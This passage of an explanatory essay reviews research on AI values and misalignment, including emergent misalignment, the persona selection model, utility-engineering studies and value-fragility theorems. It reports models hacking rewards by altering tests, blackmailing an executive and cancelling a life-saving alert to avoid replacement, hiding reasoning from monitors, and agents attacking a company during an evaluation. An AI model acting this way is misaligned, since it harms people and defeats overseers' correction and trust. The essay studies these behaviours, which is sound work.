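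Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a goal separate from its behaviour. They think it learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that we summarise these habits by talking about goals. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection could not favour one aim over the other, because in the frog's world the dots were usually flies. Belrose and Pope think the question need not have an answer, so long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But a frog in a room full of black pellets might starve, whether or not we say that it has a goal. So even if AIs have no inner goals, the danger remains if a powerful AI is likely to meet, or create, situations that its training did not cover.

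Defenders of the counting argument revised it in the discussion below the essay. They would weight each possible goal by how readily training finds it, with simpler goals counting for more. This avoids the parody, because the rule for addition is far simpler than a table of 100 million arbitrary answers. They still expect most of the weight to fall on goals we would not want. One defender adds that a sufficiently capable schemer would pass every training test whatever its goal, so even a very simple and pointless goal would fit the data. The same defender concedes that counting provides negligible evidence if that kind of scheming is not yet a realistic possibility.

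A sceptic in the discussion answers that the conclusion now depends entirely on the weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times out of 1,000, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the right figure is close to 0.6. This seems correct. We can learn very little about what training selects from counting alone, and nobody in the exchange offers measured weights for goals. Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction, though, when they put the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming does not show that scheming is nearly impossible, and they only briefly sketch why it would be hard for networks to learn.

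### From bad code to world domination

Language models have learned many human concepts, so their errors may be unlike those of the CoinRun agent. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, writing insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The models went on to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* that the models also declared themselves to be Nazis. These views have no obvious connection to insecure code.

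*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, suggests that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways because of the sort of person who would write such code. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is more likely to be malicious and less likely to be a decent assistant. The paper also mentions that training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were living in the nineteenth century.

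Experiments that change the user's request support this explanation. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned, because writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Developers can use this technique, called inoculation prompting, to limit what a model learns from bad examples.

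Models' internal activity also provides evidence. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, looked for patterns of activity that became stronger in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The pattern that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern increased the bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. In this case, the extra training seems to have brought out a villainous character that the model had already learned from human writing.

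Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, raises a similar question. In February 2025, users saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently cheat on hard programming problems. Sometimes it returned the answers the tests expected without solving the general problem, and sometimes it altered the tests. Yudkowsky and Soares include this case in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. They cite a user who reported that the model apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. But this behaviour is familiar in human students. Their list also includes stranger behaviour, such as an earlier Claude model that kept walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them.

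If Marks and colleagues are right, a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks may become dishonest in other ways too, because the reward makes it more like the kind of character who cheats. Inoculation prompting should also help with this, because a model that has permission to exploit a test is not being deceitful. Bad behaviour can also come from pursuing an ordinary goal too hard. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, as an unscrupulous manager might.

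Yudkowsky and Soares accept emergent misalignment as mildly good news. If bad traits tend to appear together, good ones may too, so training a model to behave well in one respect could improve it in many others. They doubt that this will help much with a superintelligence. The model's idea of goodness might differ from actual goodness, for instance by giving too much weight to social consensus, and it might not drive everything the model does. A system that wanted power for recognisably human reasons could also try to take over, though its actions might be easier to anticipate.

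### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues use these findings to support a more general account of AI assistants called the persona selection model. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a model has to learn how different people think and act. Pretraining therefore makes it something like an author who can write a wide range of characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

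A simple way to formalise the idea is to treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

P(character) is the probability the model assigns to a character before the extra training, and P(examples | character) is the probability that the character would produce the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant starts with a 99 per cent chance of being decent and a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. A decent assistant inserts an unrequested security hole one time in a thousand, and a malicious one does so half the time. After training on one such example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises from 1 to about 83 per cent. If the user had asked for the security hole, so that both characters were equally likely to write it, the chance would stay at 1 per cent. Marks and colleagues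 think that a strict version of this view, in which later training only updates these probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

The model's main prediction is that dangerous AI behaviour will have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than "unpredictable alien drives". Even a bizarre goal may have a human source. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal, and think Claude borrowed it from stories about AI. This offers limited reassurance, because an assistant that consistently pursued paperclips would still have a goal that no human shares.

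AI assistants make some inhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Certain strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author writing the assistant as a character, and attribute these failures to the author lacking skill or having been made drunk. This is plausible for errors in arithmetic, but the same explanation could be used to excuse almost any strange behaviour. A model that portrays a good character badly could also do as much harm as if the character were bad.

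The Assistant, the character a language model plays when it talks to users, may not be the only part of the system with goals. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this view, the underlying network has its own inscrutable aims and might one day stop playing the character to pursue them. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between these extremes, training could add a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to switch to whichever persona best holds each user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if none of the personas cared about it.

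The evidence is mixed on whether a trained model contains a hidden agent with steady goals. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a data file, which is how a purely predictive model might behave. That counts against a hidden agent. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip that would decide whether it got a task it liked or one it disliked. It gave an 88 per cent probability to the result that led to the task it liked and 1 per cent to the other, while the pretrained model it came from typically gave each about 50 per cent. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected its predictions of what the user would write. Marks and colleagues do not think that such observations settle the question.

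In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. This may be true of assistants that mostly hold conversations, but not of all AI systems. Networks that started with random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level purely through reinforcement learning, so whatever drives their play did not come from characters in human text.

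### The effect of further optimisation

Language models now receive much more training after pretraining, which could weaken pretraining's influence. Marks and colleagues expect that a massive increase in this later training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona. They saw no sign that their account had become less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially. The tasks used in training may matter too, since human writing offers plenty of guidance on how a conscientious programmer would behave but very little on how anyone would directly operate hundreds of factories at once.

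Pachocki worries about what happens when developers start with a well-behaved persona and then train it to achieve very hard objectives. Models now reason in writing, called chain of thought, before they act. Suppose a model refuses to break into a computer in one attempt at a task and fails, but in another attempt concludes that breaking in is within the rules and succeeds. If the score depends only on success, training will reinforce the reasoning that led to the break-in. After many such cases, the model may still refer to rules and permission but have learned to interpret them in whatever way lets it complete the task. Pachocki calls this reasoning "in a motivated way" and thinks it likely happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

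He gives no details that would let a reader check this diagnosis, but the mechanism follows directly from rewarding results. Developers can counter it by penalising break-ins, but only those they detect. Pachocki says that rewarding aligned behaviour can also be brittle, because it depends on how much the training covers. People rationalise too, so such a model might at first look like an ordinary careerist. But with enough training, its understanding of a word like "permission" could drift far from ours, because the scores would shape it more than human usage does.

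## What have tests shown about the values of current models?

Researchers investigate a finished model's values mainly by asking it to choose between outcomes or by staging a situation in which human safety gets in the way of its goal. Asking is easy and can cover hundreds of outcomes, but it records only what the model says. Staging a situation lets researchers observe how the model acts, though usually in a made-up story.

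### From forced choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire method that newer studies have built on. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed pairs of them to 23 language models. They asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes in case the model favoured one letter. "Preferring" an outcome here means only picking it more often.

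They then gave every outcome a utility, a number that stands for how strongly the model favours it. Models do not always give the same answer, so each utility varies around an average μ with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

P(x over y) is the probability that the model picks x over y. The function Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability, so that a gap of zero gives 50 per cent and a very wide gap gives nearly 100. The researchers fit the averages and variances to the model's choices, then check the result against choices they left out of the fit. A model that preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak would fit badly, because the kayak's average can't be both higher and lower than the parrot's. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences that avoid such problems coherent.

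Coherence in this sense is a modest property. A program that always picked the more cheerful sentence would have it too.

Some outcomes come in quantities, such as the number of people from a given country whom someone saves from a terminal illness. For these, Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Here N is the quantity and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. b is the utility of a single unit, and a measures how quickly utility rises with N. An exchange rate is the number of units of one thing that has the same utility as one unit of another.

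Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for two countries, Northland and Southland, while b is 1.0 for Northland and 0.2 for Southland. Saving ten Northlanders has a utility of 0.5 × ln(10) + 1.0, or about 2.15. To find how many Southlanders would match this, we solve

0.5 × ln(N) + 0.2 = 2.15

This gives ln(N) = 3.90, so N is about 50. The exchange rate is therefore five Southlanders to one Northlander.

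The choices behind this exchange rate could be fairly mild, even though the rate sounds like contempt for Southlanders. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model would pick ten Northlanders over ten Southlanders about 79 per cent of the time. The exchange rate is much more extreme because the model in this example responds weakly to numbers, so it takes many extra Southlanders to close a small gap in utility. If a were 1.0 instead of 0.5, the same gap would give a rate of only about 2.2 to one. An exchange rate can thus reflect insensitivity to scale, a common human failing, as much as placing a low value on some group. Exchange rates also magnify small errors in the fitted utilities.

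### Results for GPT-4o and for larger models

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a similar experiment on religion, it valued one atheist life about as much as ten Christian lives. The researchers inferred these rates by fitting curves to a large number of separate choices. The model never stated the rates, and the researchers note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

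Another experiment compared the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of life adjusted for health. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some humans.

Preferences became more coherent as models became larger and more capable. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Among the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triplets of outcomes formed a circle like the one with the kayak, the horse and the parrot. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. The researchers could also predict utilities more accurately from the internal activity of larger models, which suggests that the answers reflect something the model computes about each outcome and not just a habit of saying "A".

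Two other trends have opposite implications for safety. In their answers, larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed in future, but more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the first trend does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

None of this is very alien. People have often valued some nationalities and religions above others, and most people care more about their own wellbeing than a stranger's. The preferences of different companies' models also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. If training gave each model a random set of drives, one might expect their preferences to diverge. But people wrote all 500 outcomes, so the method could easily miss a strange value, even a strong one, if nobody thought to include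 it.

### Wording, order and forced answers

To test whether superficial changes would alter their results, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions in the middle of long software logs. For both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on such details, but weaker evidence for the exchange rates. If b for Southland rose from 0.2 to 0.6 in the example above, the rate would fall from 5 to 2.2, but a correlation across hundreds of outcomes would hardly change.

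The wording also leaves unclear whether the other group will die when a prompt offers a choice between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. A critic reran the experiment with each option listing both the people saved and the people lost. GPT-4o's exchange rate dropped from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from about 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4.

The same critic suggested that under the original wording, a model might be judging which piece of news is better. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so news that a Nigerian patient has survived it is good, while the same news about a patient in the United States might also mean that there is an outbreak. Someone could prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that Nigerian lives are worth more. The paper's lead author agreed that the questions compare states of the world, and said that letting models reason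 before they answer brings the rates much closer to one. Both findings make the ten-to-one figure a poor guide to what GPT-4o would do in an emergency. They don't fully explain the preference, since it pointed in the same direction under both wordings.

The result about GPT-4o's own wellbeing has a similar weakness, because the prompt referred to the model only as "you". When the critic ran a smaller version of the test on GPT-4o-mini, extra years of healthy life for "you" scored much higher than the same years for "you" with a note that this meant an AI assistant. The model may partly have been answering as the humans in its training text would.

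The order of the options also affects the answers. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often answered "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when the prompt does not allow it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and they found that utilities fitted after this averaging predict the remaining choices better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but forcing an answer has another drawback. The method assigns an exchange rate between human lives even to a model that would refuse to rank them by nationality in any real conversation.

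### Do the preferences carry over to other tasks?

Most people use language models for tasks such as writing, not to fill in questionnaires. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or gave it no task. The model could reason for a few hundred words before it chose.

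The broad ranking of outcomes changed little between settings. The average rank correlation between two settings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. Finer judgements were less stable, and about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. This ratio was 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.69 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model.

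These rates are not directly comparable with the ones for GPT-4o. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's utility by another's, with "no change" set at zero, so when an outcome's utility is close to zero, a tiny difference in it can shift the rate enormously. This may explain some of the most extreme cases, in which a rate changed more than twentyfold. They also compare the highest and lowest of five values, which exaggerates the typical difference. The typical shift between two settings is a factor of about 1.55.

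Still, changing the setting had a larger effect than rewording alone, at least in a companion experiment where models compared countries on traits such as beauty, culture and democracy. For Llama-3.3-70B, a change of setting significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in only 3 of 30. The checks in *Utility Engineering* therefore missed a source of variation that matters in ordinary use.

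The shifts were also systematic. All five models leaned more towards countries in the Global South when writing a video script, and more towards the Global North when they had no task. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different settings bring out different sets of values from the pretraining text, which fits the view of a language model as an author who can write many characters. Their paper does not settle whether the model's preferences change or only its prediction of what the audience expects. In either case, a single table of utilities does not describe what the model will favour in every setting.

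Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent, but in this study the most capable model's preferences varied most with the setting. Five models are too few to establish a trend. The two results are also compatible, because a model could become more consistent within each setting while adapting more skilfully to the differences between settings.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models act on their stated preferences. They first confirmed that the preferences were coherent. In seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, utilities fitted to some of the model's choices predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described the task as a competition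 and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving people of a certain nationality. One version offered an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low.

Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. If a model cared about the outcomes, it should have done better work when promised one it preferred. Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways, to check that the models could vary the quality of their work.

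| Prompt tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred work from the prompt tested |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Success funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to make an effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

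The figure for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. This is unlikely to be because the models were always working as hard as they could, since they wrote better when the prompt urged them to. They probably didn't ignore the sponsor's promise altogether either, since they wrote worse when success would pay for something harmful.

This weakens the claim that GPT-4o's exchange rates reveal goals it would pursue, but it does not show that preferences never affect behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their advice on charitable donations and the requests they refused, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. An AI that advises millions of people could do harm through biased advice without trying harder for a favourite cause. But the argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on an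 AI that puts effort and planning into bringing about what it prefers, and Zhou and Ackerman found no sign of that.

### A person in mortal danger

Staged situations test a model's conduct more directly. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed leading models in fictional companies where they could act on their own. In one scenario, a model that was about to be replaced could threaten to reveal an executive's affair. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

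In a more extreme version described by Lawfare, the model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any that it considered unimportant. An executive then became trapped in a server room where the oxygen was running out, and the automatic alert went through the model. On average, models cancelled the alert about 60 per cent of the time, leaving him to die. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent of runs, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its own replacement.

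The models' reasons were disturbing but easy to follow. VentureBeat quotes reasoning in which GPT-4.5 concluded that preventing Kyle's rescue would secure "continued American-focused AI guidance". The model acknowledged how severe the situation was but still ranked its goal above his life. A ruthless human official might do the same. The goal was an ordinary one, but in this case it was as dangerous to Kyle as an alien goal would have been.

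Anthropic itself called the set-up "extremely contrived". Few employers would let a language model decide whether an ambulance comes, and VentureBeat notes that the power to cancel alerts was meant for drills. It is also unlikely that the person in danger would be someone whose death would save the model from replacement. The scenario shows that several models, given a goal and a simple way to protect it, would choose an action that led to a death in the story. It provides little evidence about how often such a choice would arise, or whether the models would have sacrificed a hundred people as readily as one.

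The lethal and blackmail scenarios also do not seem to measure the same trait. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate of the five models Fortune lists, but the highest rate of letting the executive die. A low rate of harmful behaviour in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

These models are now more than a year old. The questionnaire by Trhlik and colleagues offers a more recent comparison between human life and an AI's interests, though it records only stated preferences. For six of the seven world regions listed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one human death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none when writing a news article or a Reddit post, or when it had no task. Someone who tested the model only in the usual way, without a task, would have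 concluded that it always put the human life first.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently from one that believes the situation is real. It might behave better because it expects researchers to examine the result, or worse because no one will actually be hurt and the story seems to need a villain. The questionnaires have this problem too. To find out whether models act on their preferences, Mazeika and colleagues asked them which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the painting or other option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but the fire was hypothetical, and a capable model could easily tell that from the wording of the question.

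A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share q of all runs. Then

observed rate = q × T + (1 − q) × R

Developers want to know R, the rate at which a model makes harmful choices when it takes the situation to be real. Suppose the observed rate is 60 per cent, as in the scenario with the trapped executive, and the model recognises half of the tests. R is 20 per cent if the model makes a harmful choice in every test it recognises, and 100 per cent if it does so in only 20 per cent of them. If the model recognises 70 per cent of the tests, the experiment alone cannot rule out any value of R from 0 to 100 per cent.

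Good results are open to the same doubt, because a model that recognises every test could pass them all and still behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. Pachocki calls it crucial that future AIs keep human values whether or not they believe humans are supervising them. An ordinary test can check this only if the model believes the situation is real.

Researchers can try to estimate q by reading the model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test. OpenAI has tried to keep this evidence reliable by not scoring the reasoning during training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide it. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at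 solving problems without writing any reasoning down, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

These doubts make it hard to predict a model's behavior from test results, but harmful choices in tests still matter. A model might mistake a real emergency for an exercise. A model being tested can also harm real targets, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

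### Has any model pursued a strange long-term goal?

By November 2025, Carlsmith had seen no especially worrying case of alien values in a model. He found familiar motives behind models' bad behaviour, including finishing the task, being helpful and preventing harm. Some models had also slipped from one recognisable character into another. He thought a few might have come to want power or survival for its own sake, which would be dangerous but hardly strange, since many people want both.

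But some chains of thought that OpenAI and the research group Apollo published in their work on scheming gave him a "fairly creepy" sense of an alien mind, though he considers it an open question how to interpret them. Odd language is weak evidence of an odd goal, since a model may use words in a private way just because nobody scores its reasoning for readability.

The most obvious candidate since then is the Hugging Face attack. By Pachocki's account, the agents tricked nobody but broke other boundaries. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour and reported in August 2026 that they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by wanting to steal the answers. Attacking a company to learn how one's work will be marked is wildly out of proportion, but the motive is easy to understand, and it concerned the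 task in hand rather than a plan for the distant future.

Neither the tests nor this incident provides the kind of case Carlsmith was looking for. Models trained to write insecure code did produce text about taking over the world, but that goal comes from human fiction. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the rarity of such incidents as evidence that it is easier than they feared. By his standard, another year without a clear case should make us somewhat less worried about alien goals in models like today's.

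If tests find no alien goal in a model, how much that lowers the chance that it has one depends on how likely we would be to notice it. Most tests are short, so they are unlikely to reveal a goal that would take years to achieve, and a model capable of serious scheming would have a reason to hide it. The most convincing evidence would be a model that repeatedly gave up success at its assigned tasks, in unrelated settings, to advance the same peculiar end. The preferences that researchers have measured so far do not fit this pattern. They change when the model moves from a school essay to a news article, and promising the model its favourite outcome does not improve its work.

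## Why might nearly right values still be dangerous?

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human morals in detail. If he is right, training that gets an AI's values nearly right will not be good enough. A developer might hope that it will be, because the preferences that researchers have measured in current models are flawed but mostly familiar.

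He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could not understand. But he thinks even that future depends on values like ours, and that without them the result would be dull and pointless.

Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes one value and keeps the rest. An AI with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not whether they matched reality, might fill the future with minds that felt they had helped a friend or made a discovery when they had done neither. An AI that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky says he is not sure this is possible.

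Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent AI would not necessarily dislike repetition. Trying new things helps with almost any goal, but that gives the AI a reason to explore only until further searching is no longer worthwhile. It would then keep using the best option it had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to the particular way we evolved.

These examples concern the worth of the future more than human survival, since people who replayed one perfect hour forever would still be alive. The examples also involve a few unusually important values, and Yudkowsky accepts that we could lose some others without losing everything. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he suggests that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only sympathy, boredom and consciousness. The examples therefore suggest that losing certain values could make the future much less worthwhile,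 but not that an AI's values must match ours exactly.

### Three goods and a fixed budget

A small example shows how an AI could destroy something people value just because its goal leaves that thing out. Suppose people value three goods, in amounts a, b and c, according to

V = ln a + ln b + ln c

Suppose a and b are the amounts of two kinds of manufactured goods, and c is the amount of habitable environment. All three use the same resources, so a + b + c = 30. People value each good logarithmically, so an extra unit matters more when they have little of it. The developers tell the AI only about a and b, so it maximises ln a + ln b.

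| Amounts (a, b, c) | AI's score | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| (14, 14, 2) | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| (14.9, 14.9, 0.2) | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The even split is best for people, but the AI's score rises with each row. Moving to the last row raises that score by only 0.12 and lowers human value by 2.18. As c approaches zero, the AI's score levels off at about 5.42, while human value falls without limit.

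The formula for V does not include a point at which people die. If they needed at least one unit of c to survive, the AI would still use up that last unit, for a gain of less than 0.07.

The same AI could look helpful at first. If the world started at (5, 5, 20), human value would be 6.21. As the AI moved resources from c to the other goods, human value would rise to 6.91 and then begin to fall. People who judged the AI by its early results would have good reason to let it continue.

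### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that the same thing happens in a wide class of cases. They make these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- Physical limits force trade-offs between the attributes, as when they share resources.
- The AI has a fixed proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits at least one.
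- The AI optimises completely, so it pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or upwards for ever if it has no maximum.

If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the AI's score, so it would not yet have settled on a final state.

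Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster, so the main theorem adds a condition. Let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that a state s is physically possible, and let U(s) be its value to people. For every number u, the set of states with

C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if anyone pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to make this true. Now pick any level of human value, however low. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation will eventually take human value down to that level or below it, whichever incomplete proxy the developers chose. The theorem also works in reverse: if the compactness condition fails, some incomplete proxy exists that an AI could optimise completely without this guaranteed loss.

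The three-goods example fits the theorem if we treat ln a, ln b and ln c as the attributes, since ln c has no lower limit as c runs out. The result would be much milder if c, the environment, could never fall below 5 units. The AI would then stop at (12.5, 12.5, 5), where human value is 6.66. The theorem is therefore most worrying for things that an AI could ruin completely. A habitable environment may be one of them, but the theorem does not show that an AI would have the power to ruin it.

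Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, variety and the wellbeing of the community, but they give the algorithm only the first two because the others are harder to measure. In a simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the algorithm is given. The result resembles what many people dislike about social media, even though the algorithm pursues only things its designers value.

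### How close is close enough?

Pretraining on human text makes it less likely that an AI's goals will omit something important, but an AI whose goals include everything people value could still make terrible trade-offs. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, a paper from Dovetail Research, gives the example of a restaurant run by an AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve more meals, or buy better ones and serve fewer. The AI always prefers more of both, but it might weigh them so badly that it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

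The same can happen with the three goods. If the AI's score were a + b + 0.1c, it would give some weight to the environment, c, but it would always gain by exchanging a unit of c for a unit of a, so it would leave no c.

Agreement in most situations does not solve the problem either. In another example from Dovetail's account, an AI controls two railway switches that can each send a train straight ahead or make it turn. People rate the four combinations as follows:

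| Setting | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it chooses the crash. An optimiser looks for the state it rates highest, so one large error about that state can matter more than agreement about all the others.

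By contrast, an AI whose ratings were only ever slightly wrong would do little harm. If its rating of every possible state were within ε of ours, the state it rated highest could be at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The three-goods example has no such bound, because the AI's score differs from human value by ln c, which grows without limit in size as c approaches zero. *Formalizing the fragility of values* similarly notes that small changes in values usually have small effects, with the exception of putting a minus sign in front of them. Adding the sign barely changes the description of the values, but it would make the AI seek the worst possible outcome.

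So values that are nearly right in every case are fairly safe. But an AI may be dangerous if its values are badly wrong in a few cases, even if they are exactly right in all the others. Developers can test only a sample of cases, and the Dovetail researchers doubt that anyone could guarantee that an AI's values are close to right in all possible states.

The researchers acknowledge that their full paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), proves only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. One proof takes a sensible set of values and adds a narrow spike at the worst state, which a network seems unlikely to learn. The researchers considered giving simpler values a higher probability, but found that the answer could be almost anything, depending on which universal Turing machine they used to measure simplicity. The counting arguments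 about training have the same gap.

### How much would developers have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that catastrophe is the usual result when a sufficiently capable AI pursues a fixed objective about outcomes. In their example, a robot controlled by a random, untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, probably with terrible results for us. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of performance and count anything below it as catastrophic.

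They then calculate how much an objective must contain about what people want if the AI is to stay above the threshold. In simplified notation, their result is

I ≥ D(v, q) / p

Here I is the number of bits of information about people's preferences in the objective, v is the safety threshold, and q is slightly above the average result of maximising the best random objective. D measures how far apart v and q are. The probability p is the best chance a capable AI would have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by a small p makes the requirement much larger, because designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be possible and so their objective has to identify many safe ones, allowing the AI to choose another when the one it ranks highest is impossible.

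Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. Nobody could write that much by hand. A modern pretraining corpus contains far more text, though only part of it concerns what people want. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount needed is prohibitive because they estimate that a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

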